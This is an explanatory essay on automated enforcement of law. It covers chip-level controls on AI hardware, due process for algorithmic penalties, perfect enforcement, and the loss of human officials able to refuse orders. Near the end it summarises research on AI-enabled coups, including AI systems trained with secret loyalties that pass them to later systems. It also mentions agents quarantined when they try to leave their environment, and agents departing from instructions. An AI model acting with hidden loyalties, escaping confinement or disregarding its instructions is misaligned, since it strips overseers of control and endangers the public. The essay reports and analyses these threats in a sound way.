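A chip whose licence or ruleset had expired could return to a fallback ruleset instead of shutting down. The fallback could permit small groups of chips with slow connections to the outside, or particular tasks that the authorities have permanently approved. A hospital could perhaps keep running an approved diagnostic model during a dispute between governments. Petrie and colleagues compare the fallback ruleset to a bill of rights, since it limits what the authorities can take away. But it would be hard to make owners update it, so any mistake in it might be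 permanent.

A ruleset normally treats every chip alike. Petrie and colleagues would let authorities supplement it with discretionary enforcement against a particular owner or device. For example, a regulator could refuse to renew the licence of a company that had failed an audit. A chip might also have to show that it was in a permitted country by exchanging signals with a trusted server nearby, and whoever ran the server could disable the chip by not answering. These measures can deal with conduct that the chip cannot detect. They also bring back an official who can be lobbied or abuse the power, although the risk is smaller if a licence from any one of several states is enough.

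### What a chip cannot check

A chip can count operations but cannot detect what the user intends to do with the result. Petrie and colleagues give the example of searching a computer system for weaknesses, which involves the same calculation whether the user wants to repair them or exploit them. They also doubt that anyone can yet define the safety of an advanced model precisely enough for a chip to test it. A developer could get around a size limit by training several smaller models separately and combining them, with some loss of performance.

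David Dalrymple, one of the paper's four authors, originally proposed chips that would enforce a treaty entirely by themselves and report nothing to anyone. But the paper concludes that key parts of this plan are probably infeasible, at least in early versions, so some information would have to go to the authorities and people would have to inspect the chips from time to time.

Aarne and Petrie are also unsure that automatic enforcement makes a treaty more stable. They compare a treaty whose rules the chips enforce with one under which the chips only verify compliance and states retaliate by other means. In their simple model, two powers keep to an agreement as long as

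W × (1 − d) × p < 1

Here W is the value of winning an AI race if keeping the agreement is worth 1, d is the chance that a race ends in catastrophe, and p is the chance that the first to break the agreement wins. With d at 10%, the agreement holds as long as p is below about 74% when W is 1.5, or below about 56% when W is 2.

Automatic enforcement could make p larger. If one state secretly found a way to disable the rules on its own chips, its rival's chips would still be restricted. Under a treaty based on verification, the rival could drop its own limits as soon as it detected the breach. Aarne and Petrie therefore think that verification alone would probably be more stable. They make an exception for a world in which a state could win or cause a disaster within hours, before anyone could respond, but they did not find such a world plausible in 2025.

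Their model treats losing the race as just as bad as a catastrophe, which they admit is unrealistic and may understate the temptation to cheat. Whatever the exact numbers, a side gains from binding itself only if its rival cannot secretly back out of the same commitment.

### What exists in 2026

FlexHEGs are still a proposal, but some AI chips already support confidential computing, which encrypts data and lets a chip prove to other machines how it is set up. Researchers have used it to build a prototype that lets one party test another's AI model without seeing the model. Petrie and colleagues expected that physical security strong enough to resist a hostile state could take several years to develop.

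Treaties that would use such chips are also only ideas. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compare eight proposals for enforcing or verifying an international AI agreement. Four include kill switches, three include licences that the chip itself checks, and seven include human inspectors on site. Koopmanschap and Barten's last resort is to cut the power to a whole data centre, which works on any chip but requires someone willing to give the order.

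Rules built into chips can't restrict chips made without them, and such chips may be hard to find. The research group Epoch AI located the buildings that house about 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, although it looked only for large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites can reliably spot data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. They expect that if dangerous AI comes to need fewer chips, the search for hidden chips will fail before other parts of enforcement.

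Controls on AI agents are further along. In September 2026 Nvidia launched a platform that confines each agent to a restricted software environment. The company says separate hardware can quarantine an agent within milliseconds if it tries to leave. Banks have begun to block outside agents from their customers' accounts. These controls act at machine speed, but they enforce a company's security policy, not the law. The register and legal instruments that AULA would add are not yet in general use.

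### Bostrom's vulnerable world

The philosopher Nick Bostrom takes the case for prevention much further in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. Nobody has drawn one yet, but this may be luck, and people cannot uninvent a technology.

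Bostrom's best-known example imagines that anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a source of electricity. If one person in a million wanted to use one, that would be 8,000 people in a population of eight billion. The threat of prison would do little to deter them, since some would expect to die and any trial would come after the city had been destroyed. Bostrom argues that a civilisation in this position could survive only with preventive policing that could stop almost anyone who started to build a bomb. He argues that some other dangers, such as an arms race that no state dares to leave, would require strong global governance.

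Bostrom imagines everyone wearing a device around the neck with cameras and microphones. Software flags suspicious behaviour in the recordings, but even in this extreme scheme a human officer reviews the case and decides whether to ask questions or send the police. Justifying the officer's removal would take a further argument about speed, for instance that someone could finish a weapon before an officer had looked at the screen.

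Bostrom does not claim that the world is vulnerable in this way or recommend building the system he describes. He warns that such surveillance could protect a despot from rebellion or let an intolerant majority control every part of life, and that a world government could go badly wrong. He claims only that the more likely a black ball is, the stronger the reason to accept these dangers. The case for FlexHEGs is similarly conditional, since Petrie and colleagues assume that AI could prove as dangerous as nuclear weapons. Neither argument helps to justify automatic penalties for speeding or missed appointments, because society can survive many such violations.

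### Moving discretion to whoever writes the rule

One objection is that automation only moves discretion elsewhere. An official no longer decides whether to punish a particular company, but somebody has decided what the software treats as a breach and what happens next. Petrie and colleagues accept that whoever sets the rules for AI chips could exert great power over their users very cheaply. The danger that one group captures this power is a large part of the case against strict enforcement.

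Supporters can reply that discretion is harder to abuse when people use it to write general rules in advance than when they use it to decide individual cases. Someone writing a rule often does not know who will break it, so they will find it harder to favour a friend or give in to a threat. Others can read the rule and object before it applies to anyone. Several parties with opposing interests can also be required to agree to it, as Aarne and Petrie propose for major states. Blycha and colleagues add that AI companies should not own or run the legal infrastructure that governs their agents, because nobody should be a judge in their own cause.

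This is a good reply when the people writing the rule are divided and cannot predict whom it will affect. It is much weaker when one government or company writes the rule alone, or when everyone can see that a neutral-looking limit will affect only one country's chips.

Writing rules in advance also depends on foresight. The drafters of Resolution 2231 named the United States as a participant in the Iran deal but did not say what would happen if it left and then tried to trigger the snapback. When it tried to do so in 2020, the other members of the Security Council had to decide what the rule meant.

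## The case against: no penalty without a hearing and a human decision

Many opponents of automated sanctions demand both a hearing for the person facing the penalty and a human decision. These demands are separate, since a program could take a person's objections into account and an official can punish people without listening to them. Much of the American debate goes back to Danielle Citron's *Technological Due Process* (2008), which begins with the question of who writes the rules.

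### Law written by programmers

American administrative law has one procedure for making general rules and another for deciding a single person's case. Two tax cases from Colorado show the difference. In 1908 the Supreme Court held that Denver property owners had a right to a hearing about a special tax, because the amount depended on each owner's situation. In 1915 it held that nobody had a right to a hearing about an across-the-board tax, because it would be impractical to hear everyone affected before making a general rule. People have other protection against a bad general rule, because the agency usually has to publish a draft, invite comments and give reasons.

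Citron argues that public rulemaking and individual hearings make up for each other's limitations. Someone claiming benefits cannot use her hearing to challenge the income limit, but the public could challenge it before it took effect. At the hearing, she can show that the agency got her income wrong.

A computer program decides individual cases and also, in effect, makes rules, without the safeguards that apply to either. Nobody has published or debated the version of the rule in its code. Citron finds that programmers routinely change the substance of a rule when they turn it into code, even if they don't mean to. Suppose a law reduces benefits for anyone who lives with a partner. The programmer needs a test that a computer can apply, and chooses "two unrelated adults at the same address". A woman who rents out her spare room then loses benefits under a rule that no legislature passed.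 In one of Citron's real examples, the code in Colorado's benefits system distorted the state's policy.

Citron gives several reasons why a hearing may not expose such a mistake. A vague notice leaves people unsure what to dispute. The systems in Colorado and Texas kept no record of the facts and rules behind each step, so nobody could reconstruct a decision afterwards. Hearing officers also tended to assume that the computer was right. Automation may also affect which policies agencies adopt. A legal services worker whom Citron cites said that computer specialists in Massachusetts talked officials out of benefits policies that would have been expensive to automate.

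This argument is weak against speed cameras, because "no faster than 50" needs hardly any translation, but it gets stronger as rules get vaguer. Coglianese and Lai argue that one program may be easier to correct than many officials, but somebody has to find the mistake first. Until then the mistake affects every case, as happened with Australia's Robodebt scheme, which reclaimed benefits based on mistaken assumptions about the law. Citron would allow automation but proposes that agencies actively look for errors in their systems instead of waiting for claimants to prove them.

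### Pasquale's four requirements

Frank Pasquale (2021) argues in *Inalienable Due Process in an Age of AI* that, in all but the most trivial or routine cases, people should be able to explain their side, have a human judge it, receive an explanation of the judgment, and appeal. He gives the example of a robot that recognises a trespasser's face, finds against him on the spot and texts him a fine. In another example, a railway system receives notice of a judgment against someone and instantly bans him from buying train tickets for a year.

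Pasquale finds support for most of his list in Supreme Court cases. In *Goss v. Lopez* (1975), the Court held that schools must tell students facing a ten-day suspension the charges and, if the students deny them, the evidence, and must let them give their side. In *Cleveland Board of Education v. Loudermill* (1985), it held that a state that grants an entitlement cannot avoid these duties by reserving the right to take the entitlement away without a proper procedure.

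Pasquale worries that governments could use contracts to get people to give up their right to appeal. In his example, a state offers disabled people an extra $20 a month if they agree to let software search their social media for signs that they can work. If the software finds that they can, their benefits stop and they cannot appeal. Pasquale thinks courts should refuse to enforce such a bargain, because people who badly need the $20 should not have to sell their rights to get it.

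Of the four requirements, the requirement of a human judge has the weakest legal basis. Pasquale relies partly on *Morgan v. United States* (1936), which held that whoever decides a case must also hear it. But that dispute was about whether a cabinet secretary had considered the evidence himself, and a program that processed all the evidence might satisfy the rule literally. Pasquale acknowledges that he knows of no highest court that has settled whether a human must conduct the hearing. He infers the requirement because all the cases involved humans confronting other humans. This is weak evidence, since the judges had no machine to consider as an alternative.

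### One agency, or one program, as accuser and judge

The law generally allows an agency to both investigate a case and decide it. In *Withrow v. Larkin* (1975), Wisconsin's medical board investigated a doctor and then planned a hearing on whether to suspend his licence. He objected that the board could not fairly judge charges from its own investigation. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. It presumed that board members were honest and could keep an open mind, and required anyone who said otherwise to show an unacceptable risk of actual bias. It pointed out that a judge who issues an arrest warrant may still preside over the trial.

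The Administrative Procedure Act, which governs US federal agencies, goes further in formal hearings. It bars an employee who investigated or prosecuted a case from helping to decide that case or any other with related facts. The restriction does not apply to the heads of the agency or to the many decisions that agencies make without a formal hearing.

In European human rights law, the main safeguard is review by a court. In *Öztürk v. Germany* (1984), officials had fined a driver 60 marks for hitting a parked car. The European Court of Human Rights treated this as a criminal matter, although German law did not, so the driver had the right to a fair trial. But it accepted that officials could impose such fines as long as the driver could challenge the decision in a court that met that standard. In *Menarini Diagnostics v. Italy* (2011), the Court applied the same reasoning to a €6 million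 fine from Italy's competition authority, which had both investigated and decided the case. It accepted the fine because the Italian courts could re-examine the facts and the law and change the penalty. One judge dissented because he thought their review had fallen short of that.

None of these cases involved a single software system that did everything. A program has no pride to protect, so in that respect it would judge its own accusations better than the medical board did. But if the same program detects the breach and then decides the case, checking again adds no information. Suppose a plate reader misreads one plate in 1,000. If a second reader is equally accurate and its mistakes are unrelated, both will misread the same plate about once in a million. If the first reader runs again on the same photo, it will make the same mistake, and the rate stays at one in 1,000. Two systems that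 learned from similar data would probably share some mistakes, so the rate at which both err would fall between those two figures.

The American statute refers to employees, so it probably would not stop an agency from using one program for both jobs. An agency could still respect the statute's purpose by having different teams build two separate systems and by hiding the first system's conclusion from the second.

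Under the European approach, a state could perhaps automate a fine from start to finish if a judge could then decide the whole case afresh. A judge can easily do that with a speeding photo, but could only accept or ignore a fraud score that nobody can reconstruct. The approach also relies on people going to court. A company with a €6 million fine will, but someone who has lost a week's benefits may not have the time or the money.

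### A parking fine under *Mathews*

The *Mathews* test weighs what a person could lose, and how far more procedure would prevent mistakes, against the cost of that procedure. If 2% of $50 parking fines are wrong, a hearing before every fine would save drivers at most $1 per fine on average. If each hearing cost $40, a court would be very unlikely to require one. A driver can object afterwards, and a refund will repair most of the harm. Pasquale's exception for routine cases would probably cover these fines too.

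Citron thinks the test works badly for software because finding out how a program reaches its decisions has a high fixed cost. Suppose an expert would charge $60,000 to examine the code. That looks far too expensive when one claimant is disputing the loss of $3,000. But if the same fault has cost 500 people $3,000 each, they have lost $1.5 million in total, and the examination would be well worth paying for.

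Under *Mathews*, courts must consider the general run of cases, so a judge could in principle count all 500. But nobody may know there are 500 until an expert has examined the code.

### The student records of 2025

In the spring of 2025, US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) terminated thousands of foreign students' records in SEVIS, the government's database of their immigration status. Andre Watson, a Homeland Security official, described the process at a hearing in *Patel v. Lyons* (2025) in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia.

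Staff and contractors ran just under 1.3 million names in batches through the national crime database and got more than 16,000 hits. After checking whether the hits belonged to the right people, they sent about 6,400 names to the State Department, which revoked more than 3,000 valid visas and asked ICE to terminate records. One batch of 735 names went to the State Department at 4:58 p.m. on 1 April. The reply came at 3:35 the next afternoon. An ICE division chief ordered the termination of the records of everyone on the list 15 minutes later, which works out to about 1.2 seconds per student.

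Watson said his staff had reviewed the hits case by case and sorted them by charge and outcome. Judge Ana Reyes replied that there had been no real process. Akshar Patel, the student who sued, was in the database because he had been cited for reckless driving. The case had been dismissed, and he said he had told the government about it at least twice.

In *Bushireddy v. Lyons*, in the same U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, another judge ruled in March 2026 that ICE had acted arbitrarily. Under the regulations, a student can lose her status if she is convicted of a violent crime that carries more than a year in prison. Mansi Reddy Bushireddy's entry showed a misdemeanour shoplifting charge marked "DISMISSED". She had no warning and no chance to respond. The government argued that terminating a record did not change a student's status, but according to its own website, students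 terminated for a status violation must apply for reinstatement or leave the country immediately. Other courts had taken a similar view early on. A judge in California, quoted in *Reason*, wrote that "the overwhelming majority of courts" had found such students likely to win.

The court decided *Bushireddy* under the Administrative Procedure Act and did not reach the constitutional claim, so it did not apply *Mathews*. That test would probably have favoured the students. Bushireddy stood to lose the right to live and work in the United States, after paying hundreds of thousands of dollars to pursue her career there. Waiting would have burdened the government little, since it could have sent each student a letter. Reyes observed that Patel or his lawyers would have answered that he was in status. There was also no sign of a general emergency. The ICE office that runs SEVIS had started about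 six terminations in all of 2024, compared with about 5,500 in the first months of 2025.

The risk of error is harder to measure. The government found 23 cases in which it had matched a student to somebody else's entry. That is under 0.4% of the 6,400 names left after checking, far below Coglianese and Lehr's rough limit of 5%. But to be useful, an error rate must measure mistakes about the violation itself, and this one counts only mistaken identity. ICE identified Patel and Bushireddy correctly and still had no lawful reason to terminate their records. The crime database also includes missing people and people who were arrested but never charged.

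ICE later reactivated all the records, but the State Department apparently did not restore the visas. Students who left the country would need a new visa to return, so the sanction was only partly reversible.

Citron's argument fits the case well, even though no programmer had mistranslated a law. Watson said the initiative did not exist in writing. Officials had in effect made a new rule that a hit in the database could count as a failure to maintain status, and they had done so without consulting the public or hearing the students.

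The case gives much less support to the demand for a human decision. Only the matching was automatic, and officials at two departments handled the lists before anyone lost a record. A simple program that checked for violent crime convictions would have cleared Bushireddy, as would an official who had checked her entry against the regulation. Under either system, a letter to her might have prevented the termination if whoever received her reply had the power to stop it.

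### Whether people decide better

One reason to require a human decision is that people may make better decisions than machines. Solove and Matsumi (2024) argue that automated decisions rely too heavily on what a system can count, which changes the nature of the decision. A benefits system can record a missed appointment, for example, but may have no field for the reason, such as a dying mother. They also think that decisions about people involve emotional and moral considerations that algorithms cannot yet handle and may never be able to. But they add that humans often perform badly when they review a machine's output, so adding a reviewer may not solve the problem.

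An argument for human decisions based on their accuracy would favor machines if machines made fewer mistakes. Kleinberg and colleagues' bail estimates suggest that they already do for some predictions. Anyone who wants a permanent right to a human judge therefore needs a reason that would hold even if machines made no mistakes.

### A judge who could be the defendant

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, argue that in a democracy, those who judge should themselves be liable to judgment. A juror who convicts a neighbour of theft could one day be on trial before that neighbour, and knowing this should make the juror take the decision seriously. Because those who judge can also be judged, citizens impose the law on themselves, whereas a machine that can never be a defendant would impose it from outside. They think this matters even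 if it does not make verdicts more accurate, and they would accept robot judges if robots could also be defendants.

In a small example from the *Patel* hearing, Reyes remarked while discussing reckless driving that speeding can be a criminal matter in Virginia too, and added, "Don't ask how I know that." She also said that very few people would be left if the country deported everyone who had been caught speeding. A judge who drives can immediately see that a speeding case is a poor reason to end somebody's studies.

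Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, replies that reversibility is a means to other ends, which AI judges might achieve differently. For instance, if the aim is to make whoever decides take the stakes seriously, a legislature could set a very high standard of proof for severe penalties. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson can answer that they value reversibility for its own sake. Evidence about how well machines perform will not settle that disagreement, because it is about basic values.

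Human officials often fail the test too. The division chief who ordered the 735 terminations faced little risk of losing a student visa, and the people who decide welfare claims seldom receive welfare. Reversibility is most realistic for offences that anybody might commit, such as illegal parking, where the least is at stake. In immigration cases, where the stakes are very high, a citizen who judges a foreigner will never face the same penalty. To cover those cases, the principle has to mean that the judge could imagine being the defendant. That requirement is much weaker, though no existing machine clearly meets it.

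In a later article, *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice* (2023), Henderson and Brennan-Marquez connect the idea to mercy, which they consider impossible to automate even in principle. A program can let off every first offender, but that leniency is part of the rule, whereas mercy means sparing someone who would be punished under the rule. But a judge who is free to show mercy may show more of it to people who resemble him, the kind of inequality Sunstein hopes algorithms will reduce.

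### Huq's right to a well-calibrated machine

The legal scholar Aziz Huq rejects a general right to a human decision, such as the one in Article 22 of the European Union's data protection law. In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), he points out that people choose the design, goal and training data of every system, so no decision is purely a machine's. The right can therefore only require a human to step in after the machine has assessed the person. Huq considers why that timing might matter and finds no reason that justifies a general right.

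Huq thinks that machines often make fewer mistakes than people at tasks both can do. He responds to concerns about explanations by arguing that human minds are also opaque, and that a defendant may find the criminal courts as baffling as any algorithm. He also doubts that a human decision is more dignified. An overworked official may discuss a claimant's failings in public, dislike her on sight and dismiss her in minutes, and some people would rather deal with a machine because it cannot look down on them.

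Huq instead proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision". In statistics, a system is well calibrated if, for example, 90% of the cases it rates as 90% likely to be violations are violations. Huq uses the term more broadly to include due process, privacy and equality. An essay in the magazine Psyche, *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong*, applies the idea to appeals. If the parents who complain are wealthy ones whose children deserved their low marks, human reviewers may raise those marks and create more errors. The essay therefore argues that reviews should examine how the whole system performs as well as individual cases.

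This worry is less serious for penalties. Suppose a system issues 1,000 fines, of which 20 are wrong. A hundred people appeal, including five of the 20, and a lenient reviewer cancels those five fines along with 15 that were correct. Errors rise from 20 to 30, but the number of innocent people who have to pay falls from 20 to 15. Criminal law has long preferred to let some guilty people go to spare the innocent, and by that standard the appeals have made the system better.

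Huq's case is also strongest for predictions, such as whether a defendant will flee, and he notes that most of the government uses he discusses are predictive. Enforcement usually depends on what somebody has already done. Here he accepts a philosophical distinction between statistical evidence and direct observation. If a laptop shows a blue screen 90% of the time, its absent owner can guess that it is blue now, but a friend who sees it has a different kind of evidence, because she would have noticed if it were another colour.

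A speed camera is like the friend, since it would have recorded a lower speed if the driver had gone slower. A program that fines people because 90% of claimants with their profile commit fraud is like the absent owner. It would also fine an honest claimant with that profile, so she gains nothing by being honest. Huq concedes that such evidence does not deter, but says that deterrence is the state's concern and gives the individual no right to object. That is hard to accept when the result is a punishment, because the honest claimant can fairly complain that she could have done nothing to prevent the fine.

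The student records show another limit of calibration. After staff had checked the computer's hits, over 99% of the names left on the list belonged to the right person, but identifying a student correctly did not establish that she had committed a violation. A right to a well-calibrated system would have helped the students only if someone had first insisted on measuring calibration against the legal definition of a violation. A student could easily have proved that a court had dismissed her case, but she could hardly have proved on her own that the system was badly calibrated, because she would have needed data about thousands of other people.

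*The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (2022) suggests a possible compromise, which is to judge a rule by how far it takes account of the individual, how uncertain it is, and how much harm it could do. A small parking fine backed by a clear photograph would need few safeguards beyond a right of appeal. Ending someone's right to stay in a country based on a database match would need much stronger safeguards, whether or not a human signed the order.

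Huq and Pasquale are closer in practice than their principles suggest. Huq would not let machines make decisions with an ethical element, which he thinks excludes them from much of what courts now do. He also expects that the constitutional right to a jury would prevent a machine from deciding guilt in a criminal trial. Pasquale exempts trivial and routine cases from his requirement that a person decide. Both would probably let a machine issue a parking fine but not judge whether a driver was careless. They disagree about severe penalties that depend on a simple fact, such as losing disability benefits for missing a deadline. Huq's approach could leave these to a machine that had proved accurate and fair, while Pasquale would require a person to decide.

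## The case against: enforcing every rule every time, and who controls the enforcer

An automated enforcer that never made a mistake would still face two objections. Legislatures wrote many laws expecting most breaches to go unpunished, so punishing every breach could be far harsher than they intended. And a government that enforces its orders by machine no longer needs the cooperation of thousands of officers and officials, some of whom might have refused.

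### Penalties set for rare detection

Suppose a commuter drives to work and back 220 days a year, and on every trip does 55 km/h where the limit is 50. The fine is €200, and the police catch him about once in 220 trips. He makes 440 trips a year, so he pays about two fines, or €400. Then a camera replaces the patrol and records every trip. If he drives as before, he owes €88,000 a year. To keep his yearly bill at €400, the legislature would have to cut the fine to about 91 cents.

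He would presumably slow down once the first letter arrived, but if that takes two weeks, he will already have made 20 trips and owe €4,000. A police officer would have stopped him at the roadside, so he would have known about the fine before he drove home.

The law may not specify what counts as one breach, because an officer who stops a speeding car normally writes one ticket. Hartzog, Conti and colleagues (2015), in *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement*, report that a system measuring speed continuously could have given a typical driver over 500 tickets on a one-hour commute. They argue that lawmakers probably assumed enforcement would take time and money, which would force the police to concentrate on the breaches that matter most.

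This is partly conjecture, because legislators may have picked €200 as the right fine for the offence, regardless of the chance of getting caught. In that case, the camera only collects what drivers always owed. But the objection holds whatever legislators intended, since hardly anyone thinks that driving 5 km/h too fast for a year deserves a penalty of €88,000.

### Fresno's water fines

An experiment in Fresno, California, shows what can happen when a city suddenly detects every breach. Fresno restricts lawn watering and had smart meters from 2013, but it still relied on inspectors to enforce the restrictions. In the summer of 2016, 68% of households appeared to break the rules at least once, but the city punished only 0.4% of violations.

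In *Man versus Machine* (2023), Browne, Gazze and colleagues describe a trial in summer 2018 with nearly 100,000 households. They randomly assigned households to automatic enforcement by smart meter or to enforcement by inspectors, and also varied the size of the fines. Automation raised the share of households fined from 0.1% to 14.3%. Violations fell by 17% and summer water use by about 3%.

Calls to complain about or dispute enforcement rose by 1,102%. The city suspended the fines and weakened the watering rules. It finally adopted new rules that in effect outlawed automated enforcement, and the inspectors went back to work.

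Households that faced lower fines did not break the rules more often, which suggests that a government can reduce a small penalty without losing much deterrence once detection is certain. But the lower fines did not reduce complaints either, so people were probably objecting to something other than the amount. Fully offsetting the rise in detection would have taken a much bigger cut, with a $100 fine falling to 40 cents, less than the cost of posting the notice.

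Some of the complaints may have been justified, because a water meter cannot distinguish outdoor from indoor use. The system classified a household as watering outdoors if it used more than a certain amount, so it could have fined someone who was using the water indoors. The backlash therefore doesn't clearly show how people would react to a system that made no mistakes.

### Breaches that an officer would let pass

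Some people have a good reason to break a rule. A driver may speed to get someone to hospital or swerve across a line to avoid an obstruction. Many criminal laws allow a defence of necessity when breaking the law prevents a greater harm. Hartzog and colleagues describe someone under a restraining order whose only way home is over a bridge inside the area they have to avoid.

A driver stopped by a police officer can explain on the spot why they were speeding, but with automated enforcement the explanation has to wait for an appeal. That is good enough for a speeding fine, but an appeal doesn't help when the technology prevents the breach altogether. If a car physically cannot exceed the limit, a driver taking a patient to hospital cannot get there any sooner, even if a judge would have excused the speeding.

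Officers also let off people who have no legal excuse. In Modesto, California, the officer who approved red-light tickets told a journalist that he rejected about 20% of the cases the camera company sent him. Many had bad photographs, but he also dismissed some because the car was "just real close". Software can copy that leniency if someone gives it a margin, but it is much harder to write down in advance every reason an officer might have for letting a particular person go.

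### How bad laws change

Around 1800, stealing goods worth 40 shillings from a house was a capital crime in England. Juries often valued the goods at 39 shillings, whatever they were worth, to spare the thief's life. In 1830 bankers petitioned Parliament to abolish the death penalty for forgery because it made juries reluctant to convict. An enforcer that applied the law exactly would have hanged the thieves and the forgers, and the bankers would have had no reason to petition for abolition.

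*The right to break the law?* (Custers, 2023) compares legal change to evolution. Natural selection depends on small variations in DNA, and small departures from the rules can show that a rule is no longer fair. If nobody can depart from a rule, legislators may not notice when it stops being fair.

Minnesota's sodomy laws in effect made homosexuality illegal until 2001, and the state legalised same-sex marriage in 2013. Schneier's *The Value of Breaking the Law* presents the argument that this change would probably have been impossible if the police had caught every offender. The same argument applies to the legalisation of cannabis in Colorado and Washington, where voters could hardly have formed a view of a drug that nobody had used. No one can test these claims, but it is plausible that people became more tolerant because they knew gay couples or cannabis users who were not in prison.

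Civil disobedience works differently, because the protester breaks the law openly. Stanford CIS (2010) remarks that if technology made disobedience impossible, Rosa Parks would never get to the front of the bus, and the state would deduct Henry David Thoreau's tax from his pay. The argument is strong against technology that prevents a breach, such as an AI chip that will not run, but weaker against technology that punishes one. Police arrested Parks, and her arrest helped start the Montgomery bus boycott. An automatic fine would have left her free to protest but would have attracted less attention.

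Strict enforcement might even speed up reform. Ulysses Grant said in his 1869 inaugural address that he knew no better way to get a bad law repealed. Anchoring Truths' *The False Allure of Perfect Enforcement* considers a modern version of this argument, in which frustration with fully enforced laws pushes legislators to improve them. Fresno partly supports the argument, since the city did weaken its rules, but the people who complained most were the wealthy and the heavy water users. Gay people in Minnesota in the 1950s had much less influence, and there is little reason to think the legislature would have listened if the state had prosecuted all of them.

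### Putting the leniency in the law

Discretion also allows favouritism. In 1955 an all-white jury in Mississippi acquitted two men of murdering Emmett Till, a black fourteen-year-old, and they soon admitted in a magazine that they had killed him. Hartzog and colleagues concede that keeping police discretion means keeping its known problems, including racial stereotyping and traffic stops used as a pretext to look for other crimes. Broad rules make such abuse easier. If 68% of households have broken the watering rules, an inspector with a grudge against one household has a good chance of finding a violation there.

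Supporters of automation can reply that a legislature should decide openly how lenient to be. It could cut the fine, or treat everything the commuter did before his first letter arrived as one offence. Red-light cameras, for example, often allow a grace period of 0.1 to 0.2 seconds. California's speed camera law, passed in 2023, sets penalties that start at $50, apply only from 11 miles per hour over the limit and add no points to the driver's record. A speeding ticket from an officer there usually costs over $200 with court fees.

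Iowa City went further and drafted an ordinance that bans automated traffic enforcement unless an officer is at the scene, sees the violation and personally issues the ticket. This keeps the officer's discretion but loses nearly all the extra detection that makes cameras worth having.

A published margin has its own drawbacks. If drivers know that fines start at 61, some will treat 60 as the limit. A legislature also has to foresee the excuses it wants to allow, and it may never review an old law. According to Custers, the European Union and its predecessor have adopted more than 100,000 legislative acts since 1957. Only those that a government wants to enforce automatically need revising, but an agency may buy the technology and start enforcing an old rule without asking the legislature whether the penalty still makes sense.

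Courts may not stop the government from enforcing every law every time. *Imperfect Protection Against Perfect Enforcement*, a student note in an American law review, argues that the Fourth Amendment, which restricts searches, offers little protection against technology that detects contraband without examining anything innocent. It argues that under existing law the government could eventually detect and punish every offence without violating the amendment.

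Full detection is most dangerous when officials can still choose whom to punish. *Imagining Perfect Surveillance* describes an imaginary machine called "the Watcher", which immediately reports who committed virtually every crime and is never wrong. If prosecutors had such reports on nearly everyone and acted on only a few, they could charge almost any opponent with something he had really done. Punishing every breach would at least stop them from singling people out in this way.

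### Fewer people who can refuse

When Soviet hardliners tried to seize power in August 1991, special forces officers refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within days. Even a dictator needs people to make arrests, guard prisons and process paperwork, and has to worry that they may refuse.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought, argues that advanced AI could remove this check by doing the work of soldiers and officials. It raises three main concerns. A leader could staff the government or the army with AI systems loyal to him personally. Someone at an AI company could train a system to have a secret loyalty, which it might pass on to later systems it helps build. Or a small group could keep the most capable AI for itself and use it for planning, persuasion or cyberattacks while everyone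 else has weaker systems.

The reasoning in their report also applies, on a smaller scale, to ordinary sanctions, although the report is about AI far more capable than a traffic camera and nobody could take over a country with a system for issuing fines. A government with access to phone locations would need few people to suspend the benefits and driving licences of everyone who had attended a demonstration.

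Suppose an unlawful order must pass through 50 officials, each with a 10% chance of refusing. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one refuses is 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or about 99.5%. If the order needs only two people, one to give it and one to enter it into the system, the chance is 19%. The real difference is probably smaller, because officials copy one another and a superior can replace anyone who refuses. In 2025, the US government terminated foreign students' records even though staff in two departments had worked on the lists.

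Kolt quotes the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote in 1976 that no emperor had ever commanded troops as "unswervingly dutiful" as those a programmer commands. Kolt thinks this is becoming less true, because programmers are giving up some of their authority to AI agents. But this does not restore the safeguard of human enforcers who could refuse unlawful orders, because an agent may depart from its instructions for reasons unrelated to whether they were lawful.

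Private companies can hold this power too. *Perfect Enforcement Of Law* (Mulligan, 2008) mentions bars that record information from driving licences to prove their customers' age, and a music industry association that uses web crawlers to look for illegal copies of songs. Custers points out that when technology companies decide what counts as hate speech or fake news and filter it out, they bypass the legislature. Automation also reduces the number of company staff who could refuse to carry out a policy.

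### Agencies that do not understand their own decisions

The US Constitution gives Congress the power to make laws, but Congress delegates much of that power to agencies. The standard justification is that agencies have expertise and can adapt to a complicated world better than a legislature can. Calo and Citron (2021) argue in *The Automated Administrative State* that an agency undermines this justification, and therefore its claim to authority, when it hands its decisions to systems it has no expertise in.

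Their opening example is from Arkansas. Nurses used to visit disabled people at home to assess how much care they needed, until the state chose in 2016 to save money by automating the decision. The algorithm cut an amputee's care because he had no "foot problems". In court, officials admitted they did not know how the system worked. They had missed the errors the claimants found, and often lacked the expertise to detect them. A federal court ordered the agency to stop using the algorithm.

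The Arkansas algorithm was bad, but the argument would also apply to a good one. Officials who cannot tell whether a decision is right will struggle to notice when new circumstances require changes to the system. They then depend on the company that built it, which voters did not choose and Congress did not empower.

Coglianese, by contrast, expects responsible automation to make agency decisions more expert. Who is right depends largely on whether an agency can claim expertise that it has bought. A food inspector who relies on a thermometer still needs to know that a working freezer should not be at 30 degrees. The officials in Arkansas lacked even that kind of knowledge. An agency could avoid the problem by keeping staff who can test the system and overrule it, although their salaries would use up some of the savings. Calo and Citron would keep both agencies and their technology, but they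 want agencies to choose tools that strengthen the reasons for having agencies.

### An enforcer that refuses unlawful orders

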